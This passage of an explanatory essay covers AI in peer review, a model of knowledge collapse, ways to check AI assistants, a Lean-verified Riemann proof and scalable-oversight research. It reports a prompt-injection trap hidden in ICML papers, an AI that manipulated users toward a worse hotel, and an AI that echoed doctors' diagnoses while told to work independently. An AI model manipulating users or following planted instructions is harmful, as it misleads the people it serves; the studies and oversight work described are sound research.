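The low figures for the first two years suggest that the detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. It may miss some AI reviews, because all the imitations came from one model. It also depends on reviews written before AI use was common, and collecting more of those is now hard.

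Detectors disagree about how many reviews AI wrote outright. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports that in reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, one detector classed 24% as AI-generated and another only 5%. They mostly disagreed about which reviews humans wrote and AI polished. Including those, the detectors found AI involvement in 56% and 66% of reviews.

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two rules on AI use (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). One rule banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their text, but not to judge the work.

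The choice of rule made almost no difference to the outcome. Among papers whose authors were open to either rule, the conference accepted 27.0% of those under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively.

But many reviewers broke the ban. A detector classed only about half of the sampled reviews subject to the ban as human-written, and 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted in an anonymous survey to using a language model. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers telling any language model that read them to include two particular phrases in its output, but this trap caught only about 1.5% of reviews.

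The ban changed some reviewers' behaviour. Among the randomly assigned papers, the detector classed 59% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% under the looser rule. If the ban changed AI use in about a fifth of reviews, the difference in average scores between the two rules would be about a fifth of the real effect of AI use. A rough calculation that allows for this suggests that AI use didn't raise the average score by much more than a quarter of a point.

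That is fairly reassuring about scores, but it doesn't show that reviewers' standards have stayed the same. Both groups reviewed for the same conference in the same year, so if AI had changed what all reviewers expect of a paper, comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it. A conference can also keep accepting about a quarter of its papers while the quality of those papers rises or falls.

The experiment didn't test whether reviewers caught mistakes either. Area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewers, rated the reviews, and their ratings were slightly higher for papers under the looser rule. They also rated longer reviews higher, and adjusting for length halved the difference. In an earlier experiment at another conference, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

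*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, and scored other papers 0.25 points higher. The larger gap for AI-assisted papers may reflect leniency towards weak papers rather than favouritism, because AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers in general and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. Reviews written entirely by AI were worse still and hardly distinguished strong papers from weak ones.

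This kind of leniency could lower a field's standards without anyone deciding to lower them. But the reviewers in this study chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more lenient anyway. The ICML experiment, which assigned the rules at random, found no such rise in scores.

If authors and reviewers both use similar AI tools, review scores could also rise every year without the research getting any better. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 papers. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each paper using its AI review. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher, although the model had done no new research, and the papers became more like one another.

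### Reliable answers and the incentive to understand

Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that a community could lose something important by relying on AI tools, even if the tools' summaries and reviews were almost always right.

The argument draws on two views of what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that people must have access to good reasons for what they believe, while reliabilists hold that a reliable process is enough. Hila thinks communities need both kinds of justification. Reliable sources spread information, but someone has to understand why a claim is true. People who don't understand a claim should at least keep checking how reliable its source is.

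When AI answers are reliable, someone who accepts one without learning the reasons for it saves time and is still usually right. If most people do this, the community will have fewer members who can tell whether the answers are any good.

A reliabilist could reply that this loss matters little. If the assistant is right 99% of the time and the analyst's own reading is right 90% of the time, people in her office will have more true beliefs if she stops reading and relies on the assistant. The physicists Hardwig describes already relied on numbers in their own paper that many of them couldn't have explained.

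This reply is convincing as long as the assistant stays reliable. But if an update cut its accuracy from 99% to 80%, an office where nobody understood the studies might not notice. A reliabilist could accept this, because believing whatever the assistant says isn't a reliable way to form beliefs if the assistant can get worse without anyone noticing. The two sides would then mostly disagree about practical matters, such as how often tools get worse and how many people need to understand a subject to notice when one does.

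The number may be very small in some fields. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before anybody understands why. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. No similar program can check a summary of the research on school start times, so the analyst's office needs people who can read the studies.

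Hila also claims that language models only pass on information that people have already justified. This is harder to defend, since a system could find a new proof, but the worry about incentives doesn't depend on it.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model shows how a community could lose its shared knowledge even though each person uses AI sensibly. It makes four main assumptions:

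1. Good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
2. People gain both kinds of knowledge from the same effort. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about her patient and also adds a little to what other doctors know. She ignores this second benefit when deciding how hard to work, because almost all of it goes to others.
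3. AI gives accurate advice about the particular case but adds nothing to general knowledge.
4. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Let *X* be the precision of a community's general knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of its estimate. Let *C* be the precision that people's learning adds in one generation, and *D* the variance that changes in the world add before the next. The next generation inherits

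X_next = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (X + C) + D]

Suppose D is 0.1 and X is 5. If people's learning adds 5, the next generation also inherits 5, and knowledge stays level. If people start relying on AI and their learning adds only 2, the next generation inherits about 4.1. If learning continued to add 2 each generation, X would settle at about 3.6.

In the model, though, people keep reducing their effort as general knowledge declines, because learning about a particular case becomes less useful. Whether the decline stops depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for additional effort falls by 1%.

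If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when AI is more accurate. If the elasticity is above 4, there can be a tipping point, and communities that start below it lose all their general knowledge in the long run. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge disappears however much the community started with. Acemoglu and colleagues call this outcome *knowledge collapse*.

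The number 4 comes from the case where general knowledge is already scarce. Halving that knowledge cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter and divides the reward for effort by about √2. With an elasticity of 4, people's effort is divided by (√2)⁴, or 4, so it still just matches the effort needed. With a higher elasticity, effort falls below that level and knowledge keeps shrinking.

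The AI's advice stays accurate, but eventually nobody has the general knowledge to use it. More accurate AI can therefore help people at first but harm later generations.

Better ways of pooling what people learn raise the long-run level of knowledge, lower the tipping point and allow AI to become more accurate before knowledge collapses. Professional training requirements could also help by keeping people's effort from falling too far. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a more drastic remedy: a temporary moratorium on this kind of AI until knowledge is above the tipping point, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this politically infeasible.

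They also point out that the model includes no estimate of how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves, although its result depends on this. An elasticity above 4 would be high, since a 10% fall in the reward for effort would then cut effort by more than a third.

The first assumption is also very strong. A patient who takes the right drug can recover without knowing how it works, and AI may supply general knowledge as well as advice. Acemoglu and colleagues considered a version in which AI produces some general knowledge. Collapse can still happen there, but some knowledge remains.

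The model also replaces everyone at once each generation. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap and that modeling this overlap would change the main results. If older people kept learning and teaching, they could slow or prevent a collapse. They would help less if they used AI as much as everyone else.

There is some evidence that people now share less knowledge in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have kept working through the same problems in private chats or company documents. Public knowledge could also grow if people use the time AI saves them to solve harder problems and share the results.

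The model's most important simplification for the analyst is that everyone knows exactly how accurate the AI is. People therefore never trust it too much, and they reduce their effort by the amount that suits them. If they overestimated its accuracy, they would make even less effort, and knowledge would decline faster. The model also leaves out the possibility that losing general knowledge makes people worse at judging the AI.

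Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a different risk, which comes from AI that combines many people's beliefs. In their model, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves what people learn across a broad range of settings. Specialised local systems improve learning, but replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

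### When a standard has changed for good reason

Suppose the analyst's office no longer expects her to read every cited paper in full. The office would have a good reason for the change if a specialist had compared 50 briefings produced under the old rule with 50 produced under the new one and found no more errors in the new ones. But the old rule may have lapsed because the assistant's summaries looked fine, people stopped reading the papers, and nobody enforced it. The office would then be following the same practice without knowing whether it was safe.

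The programmers who settled for "most" proper nouns are harder to judge. If they needed only a rough list of topics, their first rule was too strict, and seeing the model's answers helped them realise it. But if they needed an accurate list and relaxed the rule because the model kept breaking it, their standard had eroded. They could have asked themselves whether they would accept the same list from a person who could do better.

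Some old standards should be dropped. Polished prose used to be weak evidence that an author had taken care, but AI can now polish any text, so reviewers are right to give polish less weight. Standards can also become stricter for bad reasons. If the analyst's manager started to expect 30 references because the assistant can easily supply them, the briefings would look more thorough but might be no more accurate.

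An office could test its current standard on old briefings if it knew which ones had serious errors. Suppose it has 40 briefings from before it adopted its AI assistant, and a specialist who didn't use AI found serious errors in 10 of them. If the office passed two of those 10 at the time and would pass six today, its standard has become worse at catching errors. If it would still pass only two and would reject fewer of the sound briefings than it did then, the standard has improved.

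## What an individual can do to keep an independent check

Even if the analyst's office no longer has unaided work to compare with hers, she can make some comparisons herself. She can write down her own verdict before reading the assistant's, to limit how much she copies from it. She can also check a random sample of the assistant's claims to estimate its accuracy, and test herself on questions with known answers. These practices all take time, and experiments on them have had mixed results.

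### Answering first

Before opening the assistant, the analyst writes down whether she thinks the studies support the claim about start times, how confident she is, and which evidence persuaded her. She then reads the assistant's answer, and if she changes her mind, she notes why. She has to find the studies for her first verdict herself, which could easily add an hour to a briefing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar routine for accountants, with software that hides the AI's output until they have recorded an estimate. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people stick with a wrong first answer.

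If she writes down her verdict before seeing the tool's, she can't be copying it (c is zero in the earlier model), so she can learn as much about the tool from their record of agreement as her skill allows. That is a good reason to answer first, even though doing so often hasn't improved people's final answers in experiments.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a settlement offer from a company that had contaminated water. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some untrustworthy, and write an essay defending their decision. The researchers randomly varied when participants could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of their trustworthiness,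 and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Among people given 10 minutes, those who had to start without the chatbot and got it late did worst. Among people given 30 minutes, those who started without it tended to do better, though no two groups differed significantly. Getting the chatbot late also made essays less one-sided than never getting it. Eight people who had argued only against the settlement added an average of about two arguments for it after consulting the chatbot. So the analyst should work out her own answer first if she has time to do it properly, but probably not if the briefing is due in 10 minutes.

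In a trial of 70 doctors, answering before seeing an AI's diagnosis brought no overall benefit. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who saw the diagnosis of a customised GPT-4, now a very old model, before or after giving their own. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's diagnosis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw it from the start scored 85%. That final difference was not significant, but the second group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers suggest that an AI's answer is more persuasive when it comes first, citing an earlier experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (2022). This added influence helps doctors if the AI is usually right.

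People who have already committed to an answer can also be too stubborn. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from 10 datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted people's first answers, they switched only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

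Berger and colleagues propose that a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, should settle such disagreements. When they simulated this method with the recorded judgements, it was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse than AI advice when the AI was wrong.

The analyst could use a colleague in this way. If the tool is right with probability *t*, each person is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

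t[1 − (1 − h)²] + (1 − t)h²

With the earlier figures of 80% for the tool and 70% for each person, the procedure would be right 83% of the time, and she would need the colleague on 38% of questions. But if the tool were right 95% of the time, the procedure would be right only 89% of the time, because the two people would sometimes outvote the tool when it was right. With people who are right 70% of the time, a tie-breaker improves on the tool alone only if the tool's accuracy is below about 84%. So she needs to know roughly how accurate the tool is before she can decide what to do when she disagrees with it.

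### Prompts to stop and think

Answering first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, in which software makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation right away, while others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

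When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. In the forcing groups, those figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three versions of forcing worked about equally well, and most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

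Newer tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. People who questioned assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who considered changes, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The ranking of these two groups is also doubtful, because an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked questioning assumptions to less accurate feedback. Participants also found the "what if" questions more helpful, which suggests the analyst shouldn't choose a prompt by how useful it feels.

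In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people chatted with an AI that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings. Without a warning, people went along with it 71.7% of the time. A warning that appeared at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either of the other rates. *Engaging with AI* (2025) likewise reports that asking people to reflect on their confidence did little to improve how they relied on AI.

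The analyst therefore has little reason to add reflective questions to her routine. They would take time on every answer and, unlike a written verdict, leave her with nothing to score later.

### Checking a random sample

To estimate how often the assistant is wrong, the analyst can check some of its claims against sources it didn't supply:

1. She picks one kind of claim, such as what a study found, and decides in advance what will count as an error.
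2. She uses a random number generator to choose which claims to check. If she chose the ones that looked doubtful, she would learn little about the rest.
3. She finds each study through a library database and reads the relevant part without rereading the assistant's explanation.
4. She records the result, and starts a new count when the developer updates the model.

Suppose a share *e* of the assistant's claims are wrong, and she notices a share *d* of the errors she checks. The chance that she checks *n* claims and finds nothing wrong is

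(1 − ed)ⁿ

If a user notices every error in the AI answers she checks, 59 checks without an error let her rule out an error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. This is because, at an error rate of 5%, she would find no errors in 59 checks less than 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more takes 299 checks without an error.

| Share of errors she notices | Clean checks to rule out a 5% error rate | Clean checks to rule out a 1% error rate |
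|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 299 |
| Half | 119 | 598 |
| One in five | 299 | 1,497 |

If she thinks she misses half of the errors, she needs 60 more checks to rule out a 5% error rate, which would take 15 hours at 15 minutes each. If she notices only one error in five, she needs as many checks to rule out 5% as a perfect checker would need to rule out 1%.

A bad tool takes far fewer checks to expose. If one claim in ten is wrong, she has a 90% chance of finding an error within 22 checks if she notices every error, or within 45 if she notices half. Even a good tool, with a true error rate of 1%, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 checks without an error. If she finds one error, she can still rule out a 5% error rate, but she will need 93 checks in total.

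Often she will find several errors and want to estimate the error rate. If she finds 6 in 50 checks, the observed rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 24%. If she notices only half of the errors, her best estimate of the true rate is 24%.

Claims from the same summary may share a mistake, so a person checking an AI assistant's summaries should take only one claim from each. By Kish's formula, if errors within each summary have a correlation of 0.3, checking 60 claims, ten from each of six summaries, is worth only about 16 independent checks. To look for studies the assistant left out, the person can search the literature themselves on a few questions and compare the results with the assistant's list.

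### Testing her own judgement

The analyst can estimate what share of errors she notices by mixing in cases with known answers. A colleague could take 40 accurate statements about studies and secretly change 20 of them, for example by reversing a result or describing a correlation as an effect. If she catches 10 of the 20, her estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 73%. If her true rate is 27%, she would need about 220 checks that find no errors to rule out a 5% error rate, compared with 119 if it is 50%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so the test may overstate her detection rate.

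To measure her calibration, she can keep a log of verdicts she reached without the tool. For each one, she records the claim and her probability that the studies support it, and later adds the right answer and its source. She can score each entry by squaring the difference between her probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if it isn't. If she says 80%, she scores 0.04 when the claim is supported and 0.64 when it isn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. She can't expect to improve her score by claiming more or less confidence than she has.

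A person who relies on an AI assistant may wait years to learn the right answers to her everyday questions, so she could practise judging evidence with published expert reviews. She would read the studies a review included without looking at its conclusion, then write her own conclusion and compare the two. The reviewers can be wrong too, but their errors don't depend on the assistant if they worked without it.

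A small log can reveal only large problems. If a person logs 50 claims at 80% confidence and 35 turn out to be right, her accuracy is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 82%, so she could still be perfectly calibrated. Even so, a log is better than self-assessment. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely reflected the large differences in their performance.

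The analyst should keep her log where the assistant can't read it. In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors pasted their diagnoses in with each case, and the AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In 48% of the cases the researchers examined, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI was given only the case, its list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses for that case just 3% of the time. If the analyst pastes in her verdict and the assistant agrees, it may be agreeing only because it read her verdict.

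She also shouldn't ask the assistant to score the log, because it would miss any mistake it shares with her. She should keep her first verdicts separate from those she reaches after reading its answer, since each kind needs its own calibration curve.

Finally, she could write one briefing in ten without the assistant, from the literature search to the conclusion. She should let a random number generator choose which one, because otherwise she might leave out the tasks where the assistant would help most, as many of METR's developers did. If a briefing takes one hour with the assistant and four without, this adds 30 hours to every 100 briefings.

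The evidence for practice like this is indirect. In five of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the same people worked both with and without AI, and those who did better alone also did better with AI advice. This doesn't show that practice would make someone better at using AI, or that one briefing in ten is enough. But the unaided briefings would at least give her a baseline for noticing a large decline.

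### Choosing what to check with

When the analyst checks a claim, she can read the whole paper, read a few relevant passages, or ask an AI to explain whether the paper supports it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in an experiment where 162 people judged AI-generated answers about three science news articles. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs selected by a search method that matches words, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

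| What people saw | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

The first two columns of figures are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the answers each group saw were wrong. People who read AI explanations accepted 86.5% of all answers and, by this calculation, missed about 60% of the errors. Yet they were as confident in their judgements as the other groups and trusted the AI that had produced the answers more.

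A quicker method of checking can therefore take longer overall. At these rates, someone using AI explanations would need about 150 checks that find no errors to rule out a 5% error rate, which would take just over an hour. Someone using passages would need about 75, which would take about 40 minutes, plus time to recheck correct claims they had wrongly rejected.

For answers that summarised several points, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. They were also slightly more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant. The analyst could reasonably use passages to check a sample size, but she should open the paper to check its conclusion. The participants were members of the public with little reason to care about the results. The explanations came from a small model that the researchers had told to justify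 each answer, and a model that argued both sides might do less harm.

Other experiments also provide little evidence that reading an AI's written reasoning helps people. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about tutoring, people followed more wrong suggestions when they saw written reasoning, while highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding AI-written analysis to an AI's predictions didn't significantly change people's accuracy or reliance. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers benefited from seeing the AI's evidence, but adding its reasoning gave no further benefit.

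*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this kind of research and separates three things that studies often confuse: whether people suspect an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. Someone can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies reviewed measured reliance, but few measured suspicion or checking directly, so it is often unclear why an aid worked or failed.

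General warnings have had the weakest and most mixed results. In one trial, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much they followed its advice. Citations seem to help because they make checking easier, whereas explanations can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Specific descriptions of where a tool tends to fail look more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. An analyst could write such a description from her spot checks, noting, for example, that the assistant often reports a correlation as a causal effect.

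### Deciding where to spend the effort

Most people may not keep these practices up. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 6 of the 43 doctors who had to answer first didn't follow the procedure on every case, even though they were in a paid, one-hour session with a facilitator. Everyone in the other group followed their procedure. An analyst working alone against a deadline would probably do worse.

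Even professional penalties don't make everyone check AI output. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for submitting AI-invented material, yet Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving such material by May 2026. The database doesn't measure what share of lawyers check their citations, but it shows that many failures reach court despite the warnings. Money and immediate feedback improved accuracy in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but someone working alone rarely has either.

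The objection is strongest against routines that people must follow on every answer. Measurement needs only a sample, and one random check a week gives 52 in a year, though an update to the model may make the older ones obsolete. For everything else, she can check an answer when doing so costs less than

chance of an error × chance it stays hidden × chance she catches it × harm if she misses it

She can measure the harm in hours of work she would give up to avoid it. With some invented figures:

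| Output | Chance of an error | Chance it stays hidden | Chance she catches it | Harm if missed | Worth spending up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script that usually crashes when it is wrong | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10 hours | 4 minutes |
| One figure quoted in a briefing | 5% | 90% | 90% | 10 hours | 24 minutes |
| The briefing's main conclusion | 10% | 90% | 60% | 200 hours | 11 hours |

She should use her random checks to estimate how likely an error is, because the answers she picks for their importance may be harder or easier than the rest. She should use the planted errors to estimate how likely she is to catch one. If she had only a 5% chance of catching an error in the main conclusion, checking it herself would be worth less than an hour of her time, even with 200 hours at stake. Paying a specialist who would catch 80% of such errors would be worth up to 14 hours.

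## What a community can do to keep its standards

Measuring an assistant's reliability takes more checks than most analysts will do alone, but a community can share the work. Mathematicians did this in November 2026 for a proof that nobody could check by reading. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of computer code, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Other mathematicians confirmed within a day that the proof is correct.

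### How a proof checker works

The code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

In Lean, a proof records which rule, definition or earlier theorem justifies each step. For example, to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, Lean can replace each number with its definition (2 is the number after the number after 0) and apply the definition of addition until the two sides match. A small program, the *kernel*, checks the record and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The author's identity and the persuasiveness of an explanation don't affect the result. The rest of Lean's software can have bugs without much harm, because the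 kernel checks what it produces.

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had described how to test AI-written Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied those four tests:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
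2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors? Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all got the same exported proof file.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. They ran on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

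*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. A second kernel, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on and found no errors. Five days after the original release, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which six kernels also accepted.

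### What the trust still rests on

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Buzzard's post mentions that Lean has had such a bug and could have more. Using several kernels helps because different people wrote them to carry out the same exact rules, so a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others. Using several AI models often doesn't give this protection. A flaw in the rules would affect all the kernels, but two of them come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

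People also have to trust the formal statement of a theorem. If someone changed the definition of the zeta function in the Riemann hypothesis, a kernel could correctly accept a proof of something trivial. No program can tell whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, but many experts can read the statement and its definitions because they are far shorter than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had also published the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one.

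Other AI proofs show how easily readers can credit a valid check with more than it covered. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed it. Researchers also found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, doesn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that one of these researchers, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

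Passing a checker also doesn't show that a theorem is the one people wanted. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI's press release oversold a computer-checked result in theoretical physics, because the official description of the prize problem excludes that kind of existence proof unless further results accompany it. Rerunning the checker wouldn't answer this objection, which is about the theorem's importance.

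It also seems wise to judge whether a proof is correct separately from whether people understand it. Mathematicians can now build on the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its proof, but they would need to understand the proof to use its ideas elsewhere. The mathematician James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human fully understands it yet, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, hasn't decided whether to award it. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) explains that the prize rules concern both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding.

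This kind of check has quickly become easier. In 2025, Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* quoted a mathematician as saying that formalising a one-page textbook proof took days or even weeks. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. Volunteers supplied much of the labour and computing for the Riemann checks, though Anthropic gained much of the credit.

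The analyst has no such checker. A computer could verify the arithmetic in a study of school start times, but "the studies support the claim" has no exact definition, and no list of rules settles whether exam marks are a good measure of learning. Claude's success with the Riemann hypothesis also doesn't show that its summaries of education research are reliable. For questions like hers, a community has to test its reviewers because there is no proof to check.

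### Testing reviewers where experts know the answers

A community can test a way of reviewing AI output by having reviewers who don't know the answers use it on questions that experts have already settled. This is sometimes called *sandwiching*, because the AI's ability lies between the reviewers' and the experts'.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early test in which non-experts chatted with an unreliable AI model while answering questions. Some were exam questions from many subjects, and others were about long passages they had little time to read. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without it, but not as well as experts.

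Later tests used debates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories the judges couldn't read. When two people who had read the story argued for different answers, judges were right 84% of the time. When judges heard from only one person, who might be arguing for the wrong answer, they were right 74% of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI models argue instead. Human judges were then right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments.

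These judges lacked a text that debaters could quote to them. The analyst can open every study but may lack the skill to weigh them, and quotations can't supply that skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate with AI models as judges. Debate clearly beat having the judges answer without help on questions about a text hidden from them, but results on other tasks were mixed.

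Education researchers could run a test closer to her work by taking 50 questions that experts are about to answer in reviews, having analysts judge an assistant's summaries of the same studies, and comparing the analysts' verdicts with the experts' when the reviews come out. The reviews must be unpublished at the time of the test, because an assistant that had access to the answers would look better than it is. But the result would apply to her everyday questions only if they are about as hard as the ones experts manage to settle.

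Experts do most of the work, since they have to produce new answers for each test. If the organisers save money by reusing old questions, reviewers learn them, developers may train on them, and scores rise without any improvement in review.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

On some questions no single expert knows the right answer, but several can each recognise a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's problem isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from judgements like this.

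Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each. For each question, the organisers choose one specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the organisers have the right answer. If not, they have ruled out one wrong answer. Let *q* be the share of these ruled-out answers that the AI avoided giving. Its estimated accuracy is then

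(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a specialist can rule out one wrong answer to each four-option question, a wrong answer from the AI has a one-in-three chance of being the one the specialist happened to rule out. An AI that gives the ruled-out answer on 10% of questions is therefore wrong on about 30% of all questions and right on about 70%.

Ruling out an answer provides less information than confirming one, so the method needs more judgements. If *A* is the AI's accuracy, matching the precision of a given number of right answers takes

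1 + (K − 2) ÷ A

times as many ruled-out ones. For four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 times as many. For 16 options and 20% accuracy, roughly what Yin and colleagues had when a model sorted Japanese company reports by industry, it is 71 times.

In the experiments, the estimates were close to the accuracy measured with all the right answers, but varied more. On one set of hard exam questions, the standard error was about 8 percentage points with 300 ruled-out answers, compared with 2.4 with 300 right answers. The researchers generated the "specialists'" judgements from the known answers instead of asking real specialists, so the experiments show that the statistics work, but not that real specialists would be accurate enough.

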